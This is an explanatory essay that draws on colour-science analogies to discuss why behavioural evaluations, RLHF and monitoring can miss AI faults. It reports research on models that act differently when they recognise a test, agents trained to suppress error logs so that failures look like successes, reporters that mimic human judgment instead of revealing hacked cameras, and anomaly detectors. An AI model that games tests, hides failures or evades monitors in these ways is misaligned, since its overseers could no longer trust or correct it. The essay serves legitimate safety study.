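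*Colour expectations across illumination changes* (Karimipour and Witzel, 2024) tested whether people can tell how a change of light should alter a scene. Twenty people saw a picture of a scene in daylight of one colour, such as yellowish, and below it four versions in light of another colour, such as bluish. One version used a daylight spectrum, and the other three used artificial spectra that gave light of the same colour. Participants had to pick the real photograph.

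They correctly chose the daylight version 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could see that the pictures differed, since they were right 85% of the time when asked to find the version identical to a reference picture.

In a later experiment, Karimipour and Witzel also gave every surface in the three artificial versions an artificial reflectance, which made the colour differences much larger. People still chose the daylight version only 38% of the time. Another group, who also saw a small white patch that showed the colour of the light, chose it 53% of the time. When only one object had an artificial reflectance and participants knew which object to look at, they chose the daylight version 72% of the time, even though the colour differences were smaller than when every surface had changed.

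Karimipour and Witzel explain this partly by the relations between colours. If every surface shifts consistently, the scene looks plausible, as if the light had changed, but a single altered object no longer fits its surroundings. The comparison isn't perfect, because some scenes differed between experiments, but the result was similar (69%) for the five that stayed the same.

Evaluators may misjudge work when everything they see shares a fault. A reviewer who sees only programs from one AI system, all of which fail on the same rare cases, might conclude that the cases are unreasonably hard. Including a program of known quality in the batch could give the reviewer a reference for comparison, as a white patch does for judging colors.

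### When lamp makers know the test colours

The standard colour rendering index rates a lamp by comparing how eight sample colours look under it and under a reference light, then averaging the differences. Royer (2022) explains in *Tutorial* that the average discards the direction and size of each colour shift. The same room can therefore look vivid under one lamp and dull under another with the same average.

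Lamp makers also have a reason to do no better than the index requires. According to Royer, a lamp that gives the most visible light per watt renders colours very badly, so better colour takes more energy. A maker that wants a good rating for the least energy can concentrate on the eight test colours. A newer method averages over 99 samples. LightNOW's *Inside the New IES Method for Color Evaluation* (2015) points out that this gives makers an incentive to design for a wider range of colours.

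It is harder to satisfy each sample individually when there are more of them, but 99 samples are still a fixed list. Mirzaei and Funt propose a rating that needs no such list in *Metamer Mismatching as a Measure of the Color Rendering of Lights*. It uses the size of the mismatch body for flat grey. The equivalent for a set of software tests would be the range of values consistent with a given score, which nobody can calculate for a real project without a list of its features.

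### No light shows the true colour

A surface looks different under different lamps. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* argues that no light can show the surface's true colour, although many researchers have treated daylight as the light that does.

Two surfaces that look the same under one lamp can look different under another, which is called metamer mismatching. This could not happen if each surface had its own colour and people saw that colour combined with the colour of the light, because surfaces that matched under one lamp would then match under every lamp. The paper concludes that colour belongs to an object and a light together, not to the object alone. Knowing the full spectrum of both lights would not shrink the mismatch body.

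A surface's reflectance is the fraction of light it reflects at each wavelength. This is a property of the surface alone, but it is not the surface's colour. Similarly, a program's features stay the same whoever tests it, but its score depends on both the program and the test.

By convention, lighting engineers usually compare a lamp with a mathematically defined daylight or glowing body of about the same apparent warmth. Royer notes that this reference can serve as a gold standard, which gets the highest possible rating, or only as a baseline for describing differences. People may prefer a lamp that departs from the reference, for example by making colours more vivid.

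A similar convention for software would be to declare one test the official one. But even the stress test, which exposed Y, has its own bias. A program with q = 1 and r = 0.5 scores 0.65 on it, and one with q = 0.4 and r = 0.8 scores 0.68, although the first is worth 0.75 and the second only 0.6. The scores from the two tests are not enough to determine which test is closer to the truth, because that depends on V, which represents what the reviewer cares about.

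### Full information as the standard

That standard comes from defining true value as an idealized judgment, the one the evaluator would make with full information. Philosophers have developed many such accounts of value, often called full-information or ideal-observer theories. This definition explains how the reviewer could be wrong about Y without imposing anyone else's values. Full information differs from any single lamp because it includes what every lamp would show.

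The definition is hard to apply because nobody has full information about a complicated outcome. Every attempt to get closer uses a limited set of tests, which may itself miss some differences. The definition specifies what counts as an evaluator's mistake, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether they have made one.

There may also be no single verdict that the informed evaluator would reach, because the order in which people learn things can change what they care about. Suppose one reviewer first learns about rare cases from a customer who lost years of data, and another from a table showing how rarely such losses occur. Even after both have learned all the facts, the first might give rare cases a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.5. Wu's experiment, in which people defended choices they had not made, is another reason to doubt that a settled verdict always exists.

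Idealizing the judge further, as someone calm, patient and impartial, requires a view about what good judgment is, because it means choosing those qualities over others. More information can't supply that view, so part of the standard has to come from outside the evidence.

These difficulties matter more for some tasks than others. Almost any informed reviewer would object to a program that deletes customers' data, regardless of the order in which they learned the facts. How much an assistant should flatter its users is less clear, because people might still disagree after seeing all the consequences. A change of conditions can show what each person was missing there, but it may not produce agreement on which outcome is better.

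### When the system can recognize a test

An AI system may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, whereas a surface has the same reflectance whether or not anyone is examining it. A change of conditions can therefore alter the system's behaviour as well as the evidence about it.

In the software example, a program that could recognize tests and behave differently in them would have six features instead of three: its quality on common cases, its quality on rare cases and its polish, each with one value in tests and another in use. Three independent tests would determine the values in tests but not the values in use. More tests that the program recognized would not raise the rank above three.

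Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this problem "normative indistinguishability" and proves a theorem about it under three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system can act on signals that are more common in tests than in use, or the reverse.
- At least two of the systems that the evaluator might be facing behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere.

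By the theorem, no evaluation based only on behaviour in those tests can tell the two systems apart. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's questions and the system's answers. The evaluator chooses questions by the same procedure for both systems, and both give each answer with the same probability, so each possible record has the same probability for both. Collecting more records from the same tests therefore doesn't help distinguish them.

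The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which already implies that a false match exists. Two ordinary programs that differ only on an untested input would satisfy this assumption, even if neither could recognize a test. A system that can recognize tests makes the problem worse because it could answer the same question differently in use. An evaluator could then try every question that users ask and still not learn how the system answers them outside the test.

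Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation of agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are there only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The other takes a safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Their failure rates over 100,000 runs in each setting were as follows.

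| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agents are evaluative metamers under the tests, and the dangerous one did very slightly better. A few tests without guardrails would have exposed the dangerous agent. Changing the conditions works very well in this case, provided the change removes the cue the behaviour depends on.

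In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one harmless label when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated ordinary use. On new prompts with the same instructions as in training, the model gave the intended label every time. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two-thirds of them.

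After the rewording, the model also showed almost no sign of understanding the difference between testing and use. It gave the evaluation label in 458 of 1,440 cases that meant evaluation and in 501 of 1,440 that meant ordinary use. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wording. The demonstration shows that a language model can behave conditionally in this way, but this model did so because its training directly rewarded it. The demonstration does not show whether ordinary training leads to similar behaviour.

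The evidence that current models recognize tests is stronger than the evidence that they act on that recognition. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being evaluated. However, the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the examples of ordinary use, and a prompt that brings out the ability in one model can leave another near chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment tests, though a model could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

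A model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a "compliance gap" of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that the awareness models stated had only a limited effect on their behaviour. However, *The Evaluation Differential* describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests.

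Tests can still find faults and measure how a system behaves under the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they are useless, or that good behaviour in them is a sign of deception. The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of evidence. Two systems that give the same answers might compute them differently, and an evaluator with access to their internal computations could look for the difference, although current methods may not be reliable enough to find it.

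Tests that more closely resemble ordinary use would also help. If tests and use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

√(2I)

where I is the information that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in. On the scale used here, I runs from 0, when the observations give no clue, to about 0.69, when they settle the matter. At 0.005, the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. From 0.5 upwards, the formula rules nothing out.

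Even a small leak can matter when the action is rare and very harmful. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than a tenth of a percentage point would require I to be at most 0.0000005. The guarantee would also cover only the difference between the two settings, so a fault the evaluator overlooks in the test could be just as common in use.

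## What can be recovered from incomplete judgments

Another approach tries to learn more from existing verdicts, without adding evidence from new tests, by taking into account what the evaluator could see. People approved of the robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball. Given this information, a learner, meaning an algorithm that infers what an evaluator values, could reward real grasps instead of hands in front of the ball.

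Ordinary RLHF learns the judged return G_obs instead of the true return G. Lang and colleagues ask how much of G a learner could work out if it knew the evaluator's belief matrix B exactly.

### Values that fit the same verdicts

With enough comparisons, the learner knows how much better the evaluator judges any piece of evidence to be than any other. This fixes the belief-weighted averages B·G up to a constant. But several return functions may have the same averages. Two sets determine which ones:

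- **ker B**, the kernel of B, contains every change to the return function that averages to zero for each piece of evidence. Adding such a change to G leaves all the verdicts as they were.
- **im Γ**, the image of Γ, contains every return function that comes from giving each state of the world a fixed reward and adding up the rewards along a course of events. Γ is the operation that does the adding.

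Theorem 5.2 states that another return function G̃ fits the evaluator's choices exactly as well as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ lies in both sets. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G apart from the constant. Otherwise, no algorithm can identify G from the feedback alone, even with unlimited data. A metameric black is a change to a surface that leaves the colour signal the same, whereas G′ is a change to the evaluator's values that leaves every verdict the same.

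The CUDA installation is a small numerical example. A log that shows success can come from a run with normal logging or one with errors suppressed, and each is worth 11. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, the verdict is 11. It would also be 11 under G′, which subtracts one point from the normal run and adds one to the other, making them worth 10 and 12.

| Policy, with a 50% chance of success | True value | Value under G + G′ |
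|---|---|---|
| Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3 |
| Install, suppress errors | 3 | 3.5 |

Adding G′ reverses the order of the two policies, so a learner that settled on G + G′ would train the agent to hide its failures, even though it had B exactly right and fitted every verdict perfectly.

### When the ambiguity disappears

In the NumPy example, a silent log can also be read in two ways, but there the learner can recover the values. If installing Python is worth one point, the values are as follows:

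| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| It tried to install NumPy without Python and failed | Error | −1 |
| It installed Python, then NumPy failed | Python, then an error | 0 |
| It installed Python and stopped | Python only | 1 |
| It installed Python, then NumPy with normal logging | Python only | 6 |

If the evaluator thinks the last two are equally likely when the log shows only Python, the verdict is 3.5. The first three logs each have a single explanation, so their verdicts equal their true values. Comparing the first two shows that a failed NumPy installation lowers the value by one point. Since Python followed by a failure is worth 0, Python alone must be worth 1. The learner can then solve 3.5 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v to find that the quiet installation is worth 6.

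This works because a return is a sum of rewards for separate states, so the learner can measure how much a failure lowers the return in one situation and apply that figure in another. If the evaluator could assign any value to each whole sequence of events, the 3.5 could be split between the two explanations in any number of ways. Even with sums, the CUDA example remains ambiguous, because the learner can never tell from a log that a run had suppressed errors, and so cannot measure the value of such a run separately.

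### Four small experiments

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated evaluator. They trained the learner on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible courses of events, once in the standard way and once with B built in. They repeated each run ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's reading of a silent log | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with B built in |
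|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Install, log errors | Install, suppress errors | Install, suppress errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Stop | Install, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Install, normal logging | Stop | Install, normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Install, normal logging | Install, extra detail | Install, normal logging |

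The standard method failed in all four cases, and building B into it led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, since the CUDA example is ambiguous there too, so the theory predicts only the two NumPy successes. Lang and colleagues also give a case where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than the standard method would.

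In the second row, the corrected learner trains the agent to stop. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator scores it at −4.4, which is lower than the −2.5 that the failed policy from standard training would have received. So a learner that corrects for an evaluator's limited view may have to choose behaviour that the evaluator likes less, and the correction would look like a mistake if the evaluator were asked to judge it afterwards.

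### Small errors in B, and large ones

The experiments used the exact B, which a developer would never have. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where the ambiguity is zero and the learner's version of B is slightly wrong, by at most ρ in size. If the learner picks the return function whose verdicts under its own version of B come closest to the real ones, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here ‖G̃ − G‖ is the size of the error in the inferred returns. Q is a polynomial in two quantities that describe how strongly B acts on the possible return functions and how hard its effect is to undo. When ρ is small enough, halving the bound on the error in B halves the bound on the error in the returns. Lang and colleagues also use this error bound to derive a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

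Q can be large, though. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator believes there is a 50% chance that a silent log means a quiet success, and the learner thinks the evaluator's figure is 55%. The learner then values the quiet installation at 5.5 instead of 6. If the evaluator's figure is 5% and the learner thinks it is 10%, the learner values the quiet installation at 3.5. The learner is off by five percentage points both times, but the second evaluator gives the quiet installation little weight, so the verdict contains little information about its value.

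The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows B even approximately for a real evaluator. It differs from person to person, and verdicts alone don't reveal it. A verdict of 3.5 on the silent log could equally have come from an evaluator who thinks a quiet success has a 50% chance and is worth 6, or from one who thinks it has a 25% chance and is worth 11. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions.

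### Modelling the features an evaluator notices

A full B would need, for every piece of evidence, a probability for each course of events that could lie behind it. Lang and Forré replace it with the evaluator's estimates of how strongly a few important features are present, as in their example of the overlooked security vulnerability. The learner then has to infer how much the evaluator likes each feature.

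In one of their examples, children's stories vary in four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. A child called Alice rates four stories with known mixtures of these features. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving four equations gives her tastes for the features as −2, 2, 1 and −1, so she likes non-linear storytelling most and rule-breaking least. These four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any other story, provided that nothing else matters to her and that the features' effects on her rating add up.

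The method can also correct a mistaken verdict. Suppose valid code is worth 10 points to a reviewer and a security vulnerability takes away 8. The reviewer misses the vulnerability in one block of code and rates it 10. If the reviewer noticed no vulnerabilities in the other blocks either, the ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a learner could even conclude that the reviewer likes them. Now suppose the reviewer spots the vulnerability in one more block and rates that block 2. The learner can work out that a vulnerability takes away 8 points and lower the first block's value from 10 to 2, although the reviewer would still rate it 10.

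Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator can therefore miss a fault many times, as long as they recognize it in enough other cases for the learner to isolate its effect. Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. For example, if we knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories would be enough for Alice.

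The method requires the learner to know which features matter, what the evaluator believed about each item, and the actual strength of every feature in every outcome. The last requirement is the most demanding. For example, a developer who can tell which code contains vulnerabilities has already solved much of the problem that made the reviewer unreliable, and needs the reviewer only to find out how much vulnerabilities matter.

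Lang and Forré partly relax these requirements. The learner's model doesn't have to use the evaluator's features if it "covers" them, meaning that it can represent every combination of true values and verdicts that the correct model can. If the covering model is also complete, the learner still infers the right values. A broader model is more likely to cover the evaluator's features, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct model, so the learner may need more varied feedback.

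They propose building such a model from the internal representations of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. They base this hope on research with sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The approach would work only if the AI's internal activity distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code, and if someone can extract that distinction without relying on reviewers who miss it.

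### Asking the AI what it knows

The same difficulty arises when people ask an AI system what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, cameras, and an AI system that predicts very well what the cameras will record over the next hour. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally.

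In one possible future, a diamond stays in its vault. In another, a thief takes it and hacks the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The two videos are identical, so nobody can tell the futures apart by watching them. But a system that predicts the video may have had to model the thief's actions to do so. If so, the missing information is somewhere in its internal state.

To recover this information, developers could train a "reporter", a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters this training might produce. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video, and the direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into an answer.

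| Predicted future | Video | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Shows the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Shows the diamond | Yes | No |

The human simulator must give the same answer in both futures, because a person would see the same video. It also answers correctly whenever people can judge the situation correctly, and people can supply reliable training answers only in those cases. In those cases, the simulator and the reporter that translates the predictor's state are evaluative metamers. If simulating a person takes less computation than translating the predictor's state, training will tend to produce the simulator.

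In early 2022, the centre offered prizes for ways to train the direct translator instead. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but it still had a counterexample to each of the main strategies. One strategy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator gives different answers for some futures where the simulator gives the same ones. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a future that fits the video, then describing that future.

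Another strategy was to penalize sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond, and puts it up faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two video frames. The human simulator would switch from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the theft has barely changed. The translator would keep reporting a theft. But the penalty helps only if similar situations have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, inserting "not" is a small change to the representation but a large change to the situation.

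These counterexamples describe what a system might conceivably do. The centre looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so it rejects a guarantee if it finds one plausible failure. A rejected strategy could still work on the systems developers actually build.

### Different causes of the same appearance

A later approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for predictions with an unusual cause, without trying to translate the predictor's whole internal state. Normally the predicted camera image shows a diamond because the predictor's internal state represents the diamond as being there. When that state represents a hacked camera, the same predicted image has a different cause. A detector that learned the normal cause could flag the difference without any examples of hacked cameras.

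This requires an efficient way to tell the causes apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's test for prime numbers to illustrate how that could fail. To check whether a number n is prime, the test takes a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime.

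A few numbers pass for every choice of a without being prime. The smallest of these Carmichael numbers is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for a different reason than a prime does. Its prime factors are distinct, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a random number in that range that always passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime. Adding a requirement to the search can change that, if the requirement is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers. In an extreme case, a search for a multiple of 11 above 100 that always passes would first find 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that make the predictor expect a visible diamond and also meet some difficult goal might mostly find plans that hack the camera.

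Better tests can tell the two kinds of number apart. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number below n, other than 1 and n − 1, whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, no such number exists. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, so 561 can't be prime. But nothing in Fermat's test points to this method, and mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they found stronger ones. An AI system might likewise learn to predict the video without learning anything that distinguishes a safe diamond from a hacked camera.

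The Alignment Research Center points out that such a system could hardly be said to know about the hack. Rewarding honest answers would then achieve nothing, because training can't produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient program can make. Inspecting the system's internal computations would fail for the same reason. One remaining option is to add cameras and other sensors until fooling them all is harder than protecting the diamond, which again improves the conditions of evaluation.

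In late 2022, the post's author knew of no clear example of two different causes that no known method could efficiently tell apart. Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different causes are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. Primality testing is weak evidence on either side, since people eventually found better tests.

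### Where this work stood in 2026

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, the researcher Michael Winer writes that by June 2026 nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture. He says the centre has mostly set the idea aside for now while it works on the more basic problem of explaining why a network performs well.

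We can test such an explanation by checking whether it predicts a network's behaviour. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, set the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. A random sample can miss rare disasters. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a first result for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method estimates a network's average output from its weights without running it, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. But these networks are untrained, with random weights. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

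Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network isn't much harder than training the network, which Christiano considers less likely than not. Overall, Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of reaching the centre's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

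*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also tested simpler detectors on real language models, using the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. An unusual internal state may also be harmless, so even a reliable detector would show only that a case deserves a closer look.

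Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has moved away from seeking complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes looking inside models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down, which has become more necessary because the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Such monitoring could catch some systems that know a camera has been hacked, though nobody can guarantee that it catches them all. Another 2026 Anthropic post still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception that already have public benchmarks.

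### Guessing from what is usual

A learner that can't recover the missing information can still make a good guess if it knows what is typical. In colour science, Zhang and colleagues calculated mismatch bodies from measured surfaces and used the centre of each body to predict how a colour would change under a second light. The prediction works well on average for surfaces like those measured, although any particular surface may lie far from the centre.

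In the software example, a program with a review score of 0.68 can be worth anything from 0.32 to 0.98. An estimate at the middle of that range, 0.65, is 0.15 too low for program X and 0.15 too high for program Y. If the two kinds of program are equally common, these errors cancel, and someone buying many programs would get about the value they expected.

The errors don't cancel out when a developer picks the program that reaches 0.68 with the least effort. That program is worth 0.5, so the guess is too high every time. If polish takes little enough effort, the developer will deliver the worst program with that score, and the guess will be too high by 0.33. Nothing selects the measured surfaces in this way.

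Winer makes a similar distinction between learning about the world and learning about an AI model. Samples are good enough for finding out how often users ask for help with homework, because nothing has adjusted the world to look good to the people studying it. But training has adjusted the model's parameters to make it look good to people, so its behaviour in the cases they have seen is a poor guide to how it behaves in other cases.

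A reviewer who knew that the developer always saved as much effort as possible could correctly guess 0.5 at first. When polish came to require little enough effort, the correct guess fell to 0.32.
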